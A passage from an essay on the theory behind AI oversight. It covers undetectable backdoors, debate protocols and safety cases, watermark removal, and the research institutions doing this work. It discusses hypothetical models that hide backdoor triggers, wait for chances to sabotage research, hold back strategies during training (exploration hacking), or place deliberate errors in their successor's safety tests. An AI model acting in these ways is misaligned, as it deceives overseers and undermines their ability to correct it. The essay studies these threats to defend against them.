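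**Sparse PCA and shuffled codewords.** The 2026 attacks don't address these problems either, but that is less reassuring than if the problems had survived a serious attempt to solve them. Mythos found in 60 hours what two years of review of HAWK had missed, so an assumption as new as the one about shuffled codewords should be tested the same way before anyone relies on it.

The best-founded way of building **indistinguishability obfuscation** relies partly on a special family of elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. It is speculative both that the secret discoveries concern elliptic curves and that they extend to this family. If both are true, the results on obfuscated networks would have to rely on less established constructions.

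**Hash functions.** Anthropic's July work also improved attacks on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon, by less than a factor of ten. A tenfold improvement would remove a little over three bits of security, reducing a collision search from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2¹²⁵. Single-prover protocols can switch to a different hash function if one fails.

### Why a broken assumption doesn't supply a detector

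An impossibility theorem no longer applies if the problem it assumes is hard turns out to be easy. But the backdoor might still be undetectable for some other reason that nobody has proved.

For example, the reduction from lattice problems to continuous LWE is itself a quantum procedure. If someone found an efficient quantum algorithm for every lattice problem, including the unstructured ones, the argument that continuous LWE must be hard would fail. But the bank has no large quantum computer, and the problem might still be hard for the computers it does have. The bank would lose its reason to believe that a test is impossible, but it still wouldn't have a test.

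An algorithm that solved continuous LWE directly on ordinary computers would be more useful. The tampered directions are visible in the first layer of the network, so the bank could run the algorithm on them. The bank would still need the algorithm to be explicit and fast at the sizes in question. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is explicit, but it does not help at any practical size.

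Even a fast detector of this kind would recognise only one way of hiding a backdoor. Snoogle could switch to a construction based on sparse PCA, or on a problem that no one has attacked yet. Since Snoogle can use any hard problem that fits the model, the bank has to rule out backdoors based on all of them.

A much stronger result, such as a practical algorithm for every problem in NP, would give the bank a general tool. The bank could then find out whether any small alteration to a given application would change the model's answer. This question is in NP because the altered application is a certificate that anyone can check by running the model. The bank could find triggers for each application this way, but it would also find ordinary adversarial examples, which models without backdoors have too. It would still need the model's weights, since queries alone wouldn't reveal a secret tag.

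### Protections that fail along with the limits

The bank shouldn't hope that cryptography fails. If LWE became easy to solve on ordinary computers, inspectors might be able to find backdoors in random Fourier features, but customers could no longer rely on the incremental proofs. If there were no one-way functions at all, whoever planted a backdoor would no longer be the only one able to trigger it, but digital signatures and the hash functions behind short proofs would also be lost. A news agency couldn't sign its photographs, and Snoogle couldn't give a short cryptographic proof that it had trained the model honestly.

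The two sides also need their assumptions to hold for different lengths of time. An interactive protocol has to prevent the prover from cheating only while the exchange is going on. If someone breaks the hash function ten years later, they can't insert a lie into an exchange the verifier has already finished. Non-interactive proofs and signatures are more vulnerable, because a forger could produce new ones and pass them off as old.

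A backdoor has to stay hidden for as long as anyone keeps the weights, because a bank that archives Snoogle's model can examine it again whenever a better algorithm appears. Encrypted messages have the same weakness. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA has warned that adversaries already collect them to decrypt later.

CIRG recommend building systems so that their operators can quickly replace any scheme that fails. They also urge AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each, because failed attacks are also evidence about a system's security. A developer who supervises a model with cryptographic proofs can follow the first recommendation by changing the hash function, but Snoogle can't make the equivalent change to weights that the bank already has.

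## What the theorems show about alignment

Even if every hardness assumption in the table holds, the theorems describe simplified situations, none of which exactly matches that of a developer deciding whether to trust a model they have trained. The results differ in who is untrustworthy, which cases they cover, what counts as correct, and whether they concern finding a fault or repairing it.

| Result | Who is untrustworthy | Cases covered | What counts as correct | Finding or repairing |
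|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable backdoors | A person who controls the training or the weights | Models built to pass inspection | What honest training would have produced | Limits finding |
| Self-correction | The same person | Every input, if the task has suitable structure | The true data | Repairs answers without finding the backdoor |
| Debate | A model that may have learned to deceive | Every dishonest strategy, if the other debater is honest | Human judgment | Finds a faulty step, but training has to repair the model |
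| Single-prover proofs | A model, or whoever runs it | Every cheating prover, or every efficient one | A checking program, which may consult people | Rejects wrong answers without correcting them |
| Watermark removal | A user who edits the text | Every watermark, if the user can judge quality and make small changes | Where the text came from | Limits finding |
| Bounds on text detectors | A user who passes off AI text as human | The average over many texts | Where the text came from | Limits finding |

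The backdoor theorems assume that someone has deliberately tampered with the model. Debate addresses a model that may have learned to deceive without any tampering, which is closer to the alignment problem. The results on watermarks and detectors mostly concern misuse, since a perfectly aligned model could write the essay that a student hands in. A secret key can also serve a developer rather than an attacker. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), for example, presents a watermark for AI agents inspired by the 2022 backdoor.

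Covering the worst case makes a guarantee stronger, but it makes an impossibility result less informative about typical cases. The debate theorems cover every lie a dishonest debater might tell, including lies no human would have thought of. A developer needs that coverage against a system more capable than people. The backdoor theorems show only that some models defeat every efficient test. A test could fail on those models and still work on almost all the models that ordinary training produces. Similarly, no known method lets an ordinary computer efficiently factor the product of two large, well-chosen primes, but half of all whole numbers are easy to factor at least partly because they are divisible by 2.

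Under the definition of an undetectable backdoor, a model counts as backdoored if it comes from Snoogle's secret procedure instead of the agreed one. Nobody has to decide whether the bank should approve a particular loan, so the definition avoids hard questions about what people want. But it also counts deceptive models as clean when the agreed procedure itself tends to produce them, a case that matters for alignment. Debate does compare a model's answers with a standard of correctness, but human judgment supplies the standard, so the guarantee is only as good as those judgments.

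Self-correction might let a developer tolerate faults that nobody can find. Like Snoogle's model, a model that rarely misbehaves is right most of the time, so a developer might in principle use its usual answers to correct the exceptions. But the task would need the kind of structure that linearity gives loan scores, and tasks in natural language may have no such structure. A developer could also leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs, but Goldwasser and co-authors proved in an ICLR 2026 paper that external safety filters have limits too.

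### A planted backdoor and a model that waits

Suppose an AI system does honest research for its developer but would sabotage the work given a good enough opportunity. Behavioural tests can't rule this out, for much the same reason that the bank's queries can't rule out a backdoor. If a million randomly chosen tests reveal no failure, the developer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below three in a million, but the system could still fail 3,000 times in a billion requests. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and a system waiting for an opportunity would behave differently in the very situations that the tests fail to reproduce.

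The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studied backdoors as a game with a random trigger, starts from this problem. Its researchers try never to assume that behaviour they haven't seen resembles behaviour they have, as Winer (2026) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. They apply this rule to the parts of a model as well as to the whole. They hope to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from the weights, without needing to observe a failure, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

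A model can have a trigger that testers cannot produce, even if nobody holds a key to it. For example, a model could misbehave only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048. It can check the factors with a single multiplication, but no one who tests the model today can supply them. A large quantum computer might supply them years later. Someone who read the weights might notice the multiplication, as the bank might notice a signature check, but testers could not find the trigger through queries alone.

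The analogy is weaker when the developer can see inside the model. Snoogle hides its white-box backdoors by picking a secret and building the model around it, but nobody picks a secret in ordinary training. The weights result from data, starting values and updates that the developer can record, so the developer has all the information from which any hidden rule arose. The white-box proofs also require someone to replace ordinary random numbers with numbers that follow a precisely chosen pattern, and there is no obvious reason gradient descent would do the same. In Kaneko's experiments, training on labels failed to teach the models even a trigger rule with 16 secret weights.

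Even with a complete record of training, explaining the resulting model would take much more work. ARC hopes to detect structure in the weights as training adds it, and to use that structure to improve its estimates. One of its best results so far is an algorithm that uses the weights of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, to estimate the network's average output. The algorithm is more efficient than running the network on random samples, but its accuracy is an average over networks with random weights. Training gives weights structure that random ones lack, and Snoogle picks weights to defeat inspection. The algorithm is therefore compatible with the backdoor theorems, and it is only weak evidence that anyone could recognise a model that is waiting for an opportunity.

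The analogy would be much closer if an untrustworthy AI system helped to train its successor. Such a system could choose the random numbers, edit the weights and keep a key, just as Snoogle could. The theorems would then apply directly, at least for the kinds of network they cover.

### A safety case that relies on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider a similar danger in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which is that an AI system might sabotage the research it does inside an AI company, for example by reporting false results. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. They sketch one that a developer might one day be able to make.

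In the sketch, the company uses two copies of the system. One answers researchers' questions but can't run code. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it questions, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. The company trains the system through debate and keeps training it while it is in use. To show that the system is safe, the developer has to defend four claims:

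1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the share of errors below some limit ε during use.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with that share of errors.

The debate theorems mainly support the second claim. The fourth depends on how much damage a few errors can do. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before the developer can retrain it. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, can be kept to at most a constant times ρk√T. With ρ = $10, k = 100 and a million decisions, ρk√T is $1 million, or $1 per decision. With 100 million decisions it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. A shrinking average doesn't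 help if one decision could destroy the company, so Buhl and colleagues restrict the sketch to settings where a few bad decisions can do only limited damage.

The UK's AI Security Institute, where the sketch originated, uses it to decide which problems to work on. Its alignment team says in its research agenda that it is aiming for asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process will produce a system with some desired property if it has enough resources, such as training time, good human data and a large enough network. The team thinks experiments on current models may be too weak as evidence about future ones, and a full formal proof of safety may be too hard to achieve. An asymptotic guarantee would be one part of the argument, alongside tests of the model's behaviour and study of its internals.

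Theorems can usefully guide alignment research even when their conditions don't hold exactly, because researchers can test each condition or try to weaken it. For example, the stability condition in prover-estimator debate suggests an experiment in which researchers slightly change the answers to small questions and measure how often the conclusion changes. Without the theorem, they would have less reason to measure this than debate's accuracy on easy questions.

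Perhaps the largest gap in the sketch is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might never use its best counterarguments, to keep people from learning of them. The theorems concern debaters who play well, so they don't cover one who holds back. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that would be some evidence that she hadn't been holding back.

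Obfuscated arguments are another gap. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which gives no answer when an argument is too unstable. This keeps instability from producing false answers, but the system is of little use if it often gives no answer. Irving explains in forum comments that stability is also not enough by itself. Translating a computation into polynomials, as in the proof of IP = PSPACE, would add values that always provide plenty of independent evidence for a stable argument, but a realistic debater generally couldn't work out those values. The theorem therefore also requires Alice to know the right answer to every claim that may come up.

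Even if researchers closed both gaps, the remaining errors could be dangerous. If ε is 0.1%, a system that answers 10,000 questions will get about ten wrong. If those errors were scattered at random, as learning theory usually assumes, most would probably do little harm. But UK AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced model might choose where they fall. It could give all ten wrong answers in the experiments that decide whether its successor is safe. The bank has the same problem with Snoogle. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single answer matters much, but doesn't regard this as a complete solution.

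Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently make a strong argument for safety along these lines. Irving has since co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that continues the work. Resolution aims to prove asymptotic guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, not for neural networks themselves, and then to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible. It describes its projects as bets, all of which could fail. It also accepts that debate is useless if the safe way to play exists but practical training can't reach it, as may have happened with the small models that Guan and Hou trained.

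### Can debate correct its judges?

The sketch's remaining condition is that people judge the final small questions reliably enough. In August 2026, at the alignment conference ILIAD III, Irving discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said near the start that current human institutions, or anything close to them, probably can't align superintelligence. Irving indicated strong disagreement.

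In *Cat-Belling Problems*, Yudkowsky (2026) recalls asking what happens if human judges accept some bad steps in an argument for the same reasons. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if 60% of people share the same mistaken belief, the majority of 101 randomly chosen people is wrong about 98% of the time. Adding judges makes the majority more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second.

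Yudkowsky then asked what judges need besides freedom from systematic bias, since debate obviously wouldn't work if they decided by tossing coins. By Yudkowsky's account, Irving called it a good question and said he might need to get back to him. Several people at the conference later told Yudkowsky that this exchange had changed their minds to some degree.

Yudkowsky compares the question to asking the inventor of a spaceship engine that expels nothing how it can produce thrust. Every ordinary part of the engine conserves momentum, so the whole engine must too, however the parts are arranged. We can therefore know that a calculation showing otherwise contains a mistake without studying the whole design. Likewise, Yudkowsky wants advocates of debate to identify the step at which unreliable judgments become reliable before they explain the rest of the protocol. He also worries that the AI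 systems might cooperate instead of exposing each other's lies.

The comparison fits judges who give wrong answers much better than it fits judges who lack time or skill. Interactive proofs let a weak checker establish things it could never work out alone, as with the person who can't taste the difference between two wines, so computing power isn't conserved the way momentum is. But the debate theorems show that the judge can reach the verdict that a much longer process of consulting people would have reached, not that wrong human answers become right. If those people answer at random, the protocol efficiently produces a verdict based on random answers. The theorems therefore don't answer Yudkowsky's question, though it doesn't contradict them.

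Irving's forum comments divide the problem in a similar way, though Irving doesn't present them as a reply to Yudkowsky. Irving describes debate as a fast way to evaluate a huge computation that consults people along every branch. Its safety depends on whether the full computation would be safe, even with small changes, and on whether training for debate produces something close to it. Systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe regardless of how training goes. Irving calls this a big issue and gives an example close to Yudkowsky's concern. Many organisations want AI systems to do safety research under scalable oversight, and people tend to be too hopeful about new safety schemes.

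They differ over whether a better protocol could require less of the judges. UK AISI's team has proposed assuming that people are wrong about some unknown share ε of questions, possibly all in the same direction. The protocol would then check whether that many wrong answers could change the conclusion, and report uncertainty if they could. Suppose a conclusion needs a majority of 1,000 judgments, and 700 are favourable. If at most 5% of the judgments are wrong, at least 650 are still favourable, even if an adversary chose which ones to get wrong. If the conclusion needs all 1,000 to be favourable, one wrong judgment could overturn it, so the protocol would report uncertainty.

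This may answer the question about coins. The judges may be biased, but they have to be right about most of the questions that matter, whereas a coin is wrong about half of them. This is weaker than requiring them to have no systematic bias, though UK AISI's team acknowledges that it is still a big assumption about people. But a dishonest Alice helps to choose the questions, and people who are wrong about only 5% of typical questions might be wrong about most of those she raises. The limit on errors therefore has to hold for the questions she would pick.

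Splitting an argument into small steps may help, because people who misjudge a whole research plan can still be right about most of its details. It may fail if the same optimism affects their view of each detail. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, people's combined votes were still wrong about a third of the time, and plans for controlling a system more capable than the judges would presumably be harder to judge. If people are wrong about a large share of the steps in such plans, a protocol that allowed for their errors would report uncertainty about most of them.

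## Why most of this work began outside the safety community

Professional alignment researchers carried on the argument about biased judges, but most of the theorists who produced the results on backdoors and watermarks worked outside that profession and gave reasons other than alignment for their work. The table lists eight of the main papers by the year each first appeared online.

| Result | Where the authors worked | Where it appeared | Problem the authors wanted to solve |
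|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, 2018 | OpenAI | Online preprint | Training AI systems on goals too complicated for people to judge directly |
| Undetectable backdoors, 2022 | UC Berkeley, MIT, Institute for Advanced Study | FOCS, a theory conference | Trusting a model that someone else trained |
| Undetectable watermarks, 2023 | Columbia, UC Berkeley, Princeton | COLT, a learning theory conference | Recognising AI text without lowering its quality |
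| Removal of watermarks, 2023 | Harvard, George Mason, Sapienza | ICML, a machine learning conference | Misinformation, phishing and academic cheating |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | Google DeepMind | ICML | Supervising capable models with few human judgments |
| Backdoor game with a random trigger, 2024 | Alignment Research Center | ITCS, a theory conference | Models that only pretend to cooperate |
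| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | Google DeepMind, UK AI Security Institute | Online preprint | Dishonest arguments too large to check |
| Single-prover proofs with human judgment, 2026 | MIT | Online preprint | Verifying that a model's output matches people's intentions |

Four of the eight papers, including the oldest, came from AI companies' safety researchers, a government institute or an alignment group. The popular account that cryptographers solved problems alignment researchers had overlooked is roughly right for backdoors and watermarks, where university groups also did most of the follow-up work, but wrong for debate.

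Goldwasser and colleagues said they had in mind customers of commercial services such as Amazon SageMaker and Microsoft Azure, who lack the computers or expertise to train a model themselves. They concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume it may contain a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues said they wanted to give policymakers realistic expectations of watermarking. The university authors' funders included the US National Science Foundation, the military research agency DARPA, the Carlsberg Foundation, an EU recovery fund, and companies such as Accenture and Lockheed Martin, which gave gifts. None of these funders was set up to support alignment research.

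The line between insiders and outsiders is sometimes blurred. Aaronson devised his watermark at OpenAI, but for much the same uses as the university groups had in mind, such as catching plagiarism and propaganda. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment theorist who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper and the 2024 backdoor paper, had earlier worked in cryptography, publishing a paper on quantum money with Aaronson in 2012.

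### Definitions made for dishonest parties

One explanation is that cryptographers already had the right definitions. They routinely assume that somebody is lying and ask what the others can still be sure of.

By 2022, security researchers had been planting and detecting backdoors in neural networks for about five years. In their paper that year, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this research mostly used "undetectable" informally. Without a definition, they argue, the field risked "cat-and-mouse games" in which one group announced a better way to hide backdoors and another a better way to find them. They could supply a definition because cryptographers had been using computational indistinguishability since the 1980s.

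Most of their other tools were old too. Goldwasser helped define secure digital signatures in the 1980s. The paper suggests that a bank that wants random numbers it can trust could have a group of servers run a coin-flipping protocol that Manuel Blum published in 1981, which works as long as at least one server is honest. The main new tool was continuous LWE, which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and two colleagues introduced in 2021. The white-box theorem for random Fourier features relies on their hardness result, so nobody could have proved the theorem in this form much earlier.

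The paper also continued Goldwasser's earlier research. Since 2008 she had worked on checking computations run on rented computers, and in 2021 she and three colleagues published a paper on using interactive proofs to verify the results of machine learning. Asking whether a dishonest trainer could hide something in a model was a natural next step, even for someone with no interest in alignment. Boaz Barak, who co-wrote the paper on removing watermarks, had a similar background. In 2001 he and six colleagues had proved that the strongest form of program obfuscation is impossible.

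But alignment researchers could use old theorems too. Those who proved that debate reaches PSPACE followed an argument from 1981, though they weren't specialists in competing provers. Familiarity with the tools explains why cryptographers could answer the question about backdoors so quickly once they asked it, but not why nobody in AI safety asked it first.

### Questions that need no theory of goals

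Another explanation is that the outsiders could state their questions without defining what it means for a machine to want something. The bank compares a model with what honest training would have produced, and a watermark detector only has to determine where a text came from. Anyone trying to prove that a system pursues its designers' intentions would first have to define "pursue" and "intentions".

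This is true of all eight papers in the table. Debate avoids the problem by treating human judgment as the standard of truth, and the backdoor game defines a fault as a changed output. Since all eight papers avoid the problem, avoiding it can't explain why insiders wrote some of them and outsiders wrote the rest, but it does help explain which questions about AI systems led to theorems.

Some alignment researchers now want to extend this approach to words that seem to require a theory of mind. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, asks for a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness. It tentatively suggests that a system is honest if no small circuit, even with access to the system's own abilities, can do much better than chance at telling the system's correct runs from its incorrect ones. Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong. If no simple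 test can tell those errors from its correct answers, the model counts as having given its best guess each time. If the errors all concern the safety of its successor, a simple test can pick them out, and the model fails the definition. This defines honesty as a kind of indistinguishability, much as cryptographers define secrecy.

### What conferences reward

Theory conferences favor precise questions with surprising answers, such as "no efficient test can find the backdoor." A vaguer result about whether training tends to produce deceptive models would be harder to publish there, even if it mattered more. This preference could have drawn theorists to backdoors and watermarks and away from the rest of alignment.

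There is only modest evidence for this explanation. Three of the eight papers appeared at theory conferences, and one of those came from the Alignment Research Center. The 2018 debate paper became one of the most influential in the area as a preprint. None of the university authors has cited conferences' preferences as a reason, though few people would give such a reason.

There is some indirect evidence that academic incentives matter. Three researchers announced the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in August 2026. It says it values sharing ideas over being first to publish, and it promises to protect the credit and careers of junior researchers, who have most to lose from sharing early. In September, the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman co-founded a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will bypass academic peer review to publish faster, according to Be Giant's *Canada's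 star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. The founders of both institutes seem to think that the usual academic rewards slow this work.

### Other problems and few people

The backdoor theorems concern what an inspector can find out about a very capable system, but alignment theorists in the 2010s mostly worked on other questions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, one of the oldest groups in the field, studied what such a system would do, including how an ideal agent should make decisions, reason about its own reasoning and accept correction.

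Disagreement about how training generalises may also have mattered. Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2018 debate paper who now heads Anthropic, disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Irving said Amodei thought that a model trained on enough good behaviour would generalise to more good behaviour as it grew. Irving expected a sharp change once models became more capable than people, because none of the training data would come from that situation.

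Irving's later experience at DeepMind made him more doubtful about generalisation. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot trained to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but would write racist poems. Someone who trusts generalisation more than Irving does has less reason to look for theorems about untested inputs.

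The UK's AI Security Institute also thought the field had neglected some subjects, including complexity theory. When it launched a funding programme called the Alignment Project in July 2025, it said it had deliberately chosen "areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". This is a funder's opinion, but the institute's researchers had worked on debate for years and knew what others in the field were doing.

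The field was also small. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the largest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That figure excludes what AI companies spent on their own researchers, who produced most of the debate theorems. But Resolution said in its June 2026 launch announcement that alignment had no large organisation focused on theory.

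A lack of funding seems to be part of why more outsiders hadn't joined. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project's first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. An application doesn't prove that the applicant would have worked on alignment earlier with funding, since researchers often redescribe existing plans to suit a new funder. Still, so many applications would be surprising if theorists had stayed away because the subject didn't interest them.

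Safety researchers proved many of the results on debate but few of those on backdoors. Their choice of problems explains this better than the field's small size, which would have limited the number of theorems on every topic. Debate was a proposal for training AI systems, and people at OpenAI and DeepMind were trying to train them. Researchers who wanted an aligned model had little reason to study watermarks, which mostly concern misuse.

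### Relevance that others noticed later

Part of the pattern may come from selecting papers in hindsight. Suppose theorists publish a thousand papers about dishonest parties, for all sorts of reasons, and ten turn out to bear on AI alignment. Anyone who collects those ten and leaves out the other 990 will see outsiders who seem to have anticipated the safety community's needs.

Later readers made most of the connection between the backdoor results and alignment. In 2022, Goldwasser and her coauthors presented backdoors as a risk of outsourcing training. Two years later, the Alignment Research Center used them as an analogy for models that only pretend to cooperate. UK AISI then cited Goldwasser's papers alongside the Center's in its list of open problems, under the question of how to detect a system that behaves well in evaluations and harmfully afterwards.

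Cryptographers have proved at least as much about watermarks, and researchers had been hiding marks in digital images since the 1990s, long before language models. UK AISI's list of complexity problems includes debate, proofs by a single system and backdoors, but not watermarks. AISI took up the outside results that helped with its own problem and left the others. If it had been looking for ways to catch fraud, it might well have made the opposite choice.

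Selection of this kind can't explain the debate papers or the single-prover paper by Chen and colleagues, which had AI safety as their stated purpose from the start. It also doesn't explain why anyone proved the backdoor theorems. But a small field surrounded by a much larger one would borrow many of the larger field's results even if cryptographers had no special insight into AI. The 2022 paper shows that cryptographers did have an advantage in definitions, but the difference in size between the fields makes it hard to say how much of the pattern that advantage explains.

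### An agenda written for complexity theorists

The division has narrowed since 2025, partly because safety organisations began to publish problems in a form outside theorists could work on. The Alignment Project grew from just over £15 million to £27 million and funded 60 projects in fields from mathematics to economics and cognitive science. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* said that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe and that the company wanted to support ideas people could pursue outside the leading labs.

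The complexity agenda is unusually specific. Besides the definition of honesty, it includes ten problems about debate, such as whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate needs as much computation as it has in the proof, and whether a protocol could stop debaters from holding back their best answers.

One problem in UK AISI's agenda, whether the protocol's definition of stability was the right one, proved important. UK AISI remarked that the definition treated the claims as a sequence, each depending on those before it. As described earlier, three outside theorists later found that the theorem based on this definition was wrong. UK AISI had presented the definition as something to improve and apparently didn't know that the proof failed.

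Another problem connects the backdoor theorems with interpretability research. Most encryption needs large circuits, so UK AISI asks whether the results on the hardness of detecting backdoors would still hold for a model that researchers could describe as a small circuit they understand. That circuit would call on other parts they don't understand, such as rules of thumb the model has learned. A university cryptographer could work on this question without access to any company's systems. UK AISI also asks whether a developer could use a backdoor for protection, for instance to keep a model from considering certain harmful plans.

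The single-prover paper shows how far the two communities have come together. All three authors are at MIT, and one of them, Yael Kalai, is a leading researcher on proofs for rented computation. Chen and colleagues thank the Alignment Project for its support and cite Barnes's forum post on obfuscated arguments alongside the classic papers on interactive proofs. They also adopt a requirement from UK AISI's researchers, that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Those researchers used debate to meet the requirement, while Chen and colleagues looked for a method that needs no second system. The institute, whose chief scientist invented debate, helped to fund this search for an alternative.

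UK AISI had planned to open a second round of the programme in the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely this year, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Individual grants have also brought theorists into the field. Good Ventures reports that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $1.65 million over three years for Aaronson's research on AI safety and complexity theory at the University of Texas.

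### Two new organisations

In June 2026, Irving left the UK institute to start Resolution, then called Sequent. Members of the institute's alignment team joined him, as did Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory, a branch of pure mathematics, to neural networks. Daniel Murfet, who leads research at Timaeus, had given up a permanent university post in mathematics to work on alignment. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to let the director of each research area choose their own problems and people.

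One reason for putting everyone in a single organisation is speed. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives within a few years, they will have very few exchanges. The founders also expect theorists from different fields to help one another. For example, attempts to explain models' behaviour from their weights have led to conjectures in complexity theory that complexity theorists with other specialties might be able to settle.

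Resolution soon secured a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the second week of July, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls it the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. The full $160 million is about 13 times what Coefficient Giving spent on all technical alignment projects in 2024, though Resolution will presumably spend it over several years.

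Two of RESI's three founders, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, are cryptographers who co-wrote the 2022 backdoor paper. The third, Adam Tauman Kalai, left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start the institute, which is in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its possible research subjects include verification, incentives, cryptographic mechanisms and the law.

RESI's founders want AI safety to develop as their own field, cryptography, did. Encryption schemes used to be improvised, and they were "constantly broken, red-teamed, and patched". Modern cryptography began when researchers defined security precisely and then invented tools, such as public-key encryption, digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, that met the definitions under stated assumptions. The founders say that testing is essential for finding failures but can't rule out a whole class of them. They want developers to specify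 a safety property and then build a mechanism whose guarantee they can analyse before anyone uses the system.

The comparison is limited because the designer of a cipher chooses every step and can pick steps that make a proof possible, while nobody chooses the weights of a trained model individually. RESI responds that science can study which systems people could build as well as the ones that exist, so it plans to design protocols and architectures around models. Cryptographers could also define secrecy without knowing what any message meant, but it is less clear that anyone can define safety without saying what people want. UK AISI's proposed definition of honesty suggests how part of this might be done.

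Time may be the greater difficulty. The first public proposal for public-key cryptography came in 1976, zero-knowledge proofs followed in 1985, and decades of attacks on the new tools came after that. Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years. RESI answers the question of whether its approach is fast enough with "It has to be", and points out that definitions and impossibility results can help with current systems in the meantime.

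Both organisations hope AI will save them time. In one early test, a Resolution researcher had AI agents translate a major theorem about singularities into the proof-checking language Lean. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that the work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced roughly 600,000 lines. The agents followed existing proofs and a detailed 112-page plan. Resolution acknowledges that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, which is also what RESI's founders think cryptographers did best. The test is therefore better evidence of how fast AI can check ideas than of how fast it can find the right ones.

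### What the outsiders gained and lost

Working outside AI companies made it easier to publish bad news. Zhang and colleagues posted their proof in November 2023, four months after seven AI companies had promised the White House to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks. None of them worked for those companies or depended on an alignment funder. Resolution gives a similar reason for staying independent: "We might need to yell". Its researchers expect that if they find only obstacles to alignment, it will be easier to say so loudly from outside. They also think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

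But insiders have published bad news too. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which was a serious setback for OpenAI's own proposal. And outsiders become less independent as they receive safety funding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all contribute to the Alignment Project, and Resolution starts with a single funder. The paper by Chen and colleagues is encouraging because the programme supported work that competes with debate, but one paper is little evidence of how funders will react to results they dislike.

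The outsiders also brought readers who could find mistakes. An anonymous reviewer noticed that an assumption behind the first pseudorandom codes was false for the chosen parameters, and the error in prover-estimator debate was found in much the same way. One mistake was made outside the safety community and the other inside it. Readers could locate both because the papers stated exactly what they assumed, whereas an informal argument that a training method is safe is much harder to refute.

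The main drawback was distance from real training. The white-box backdoors of 2022 exist only in networks with one hidden layer, and Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks satisfy their conditions. But theorems from inside the safety community are also far from practice. The first debate theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Resolution describes its future proofs as "toy" ones that will always need experiments alongside them. This distance seems to come from proving theorems about such complicated systems, regardless of who employs the researchers.

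Where theorists work makes more difference to what they can try out. Irving hired Barnes at OpenAI to run the debates between people that exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments. Irving told 80,000 Hours that "this was found first in empirics" and that the theoretical model was easy to write down afterwards. A cryptographer working only from the 2018 paper could have spent years improving its theorem without finding the problem.

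The new organisations are trying to get such experience without joining a company. RESI plans to test its constructions in real systems and to invite visitors from the leading labs. Resolution expects that companies will increasingly withhold their most capable models for long periods, and may refuse to share them with outside groups that haven't invested heavily in security. Small groups of theorists can rarely afford that investment, so someone inside a company may again be the first to notice the next important flaw.
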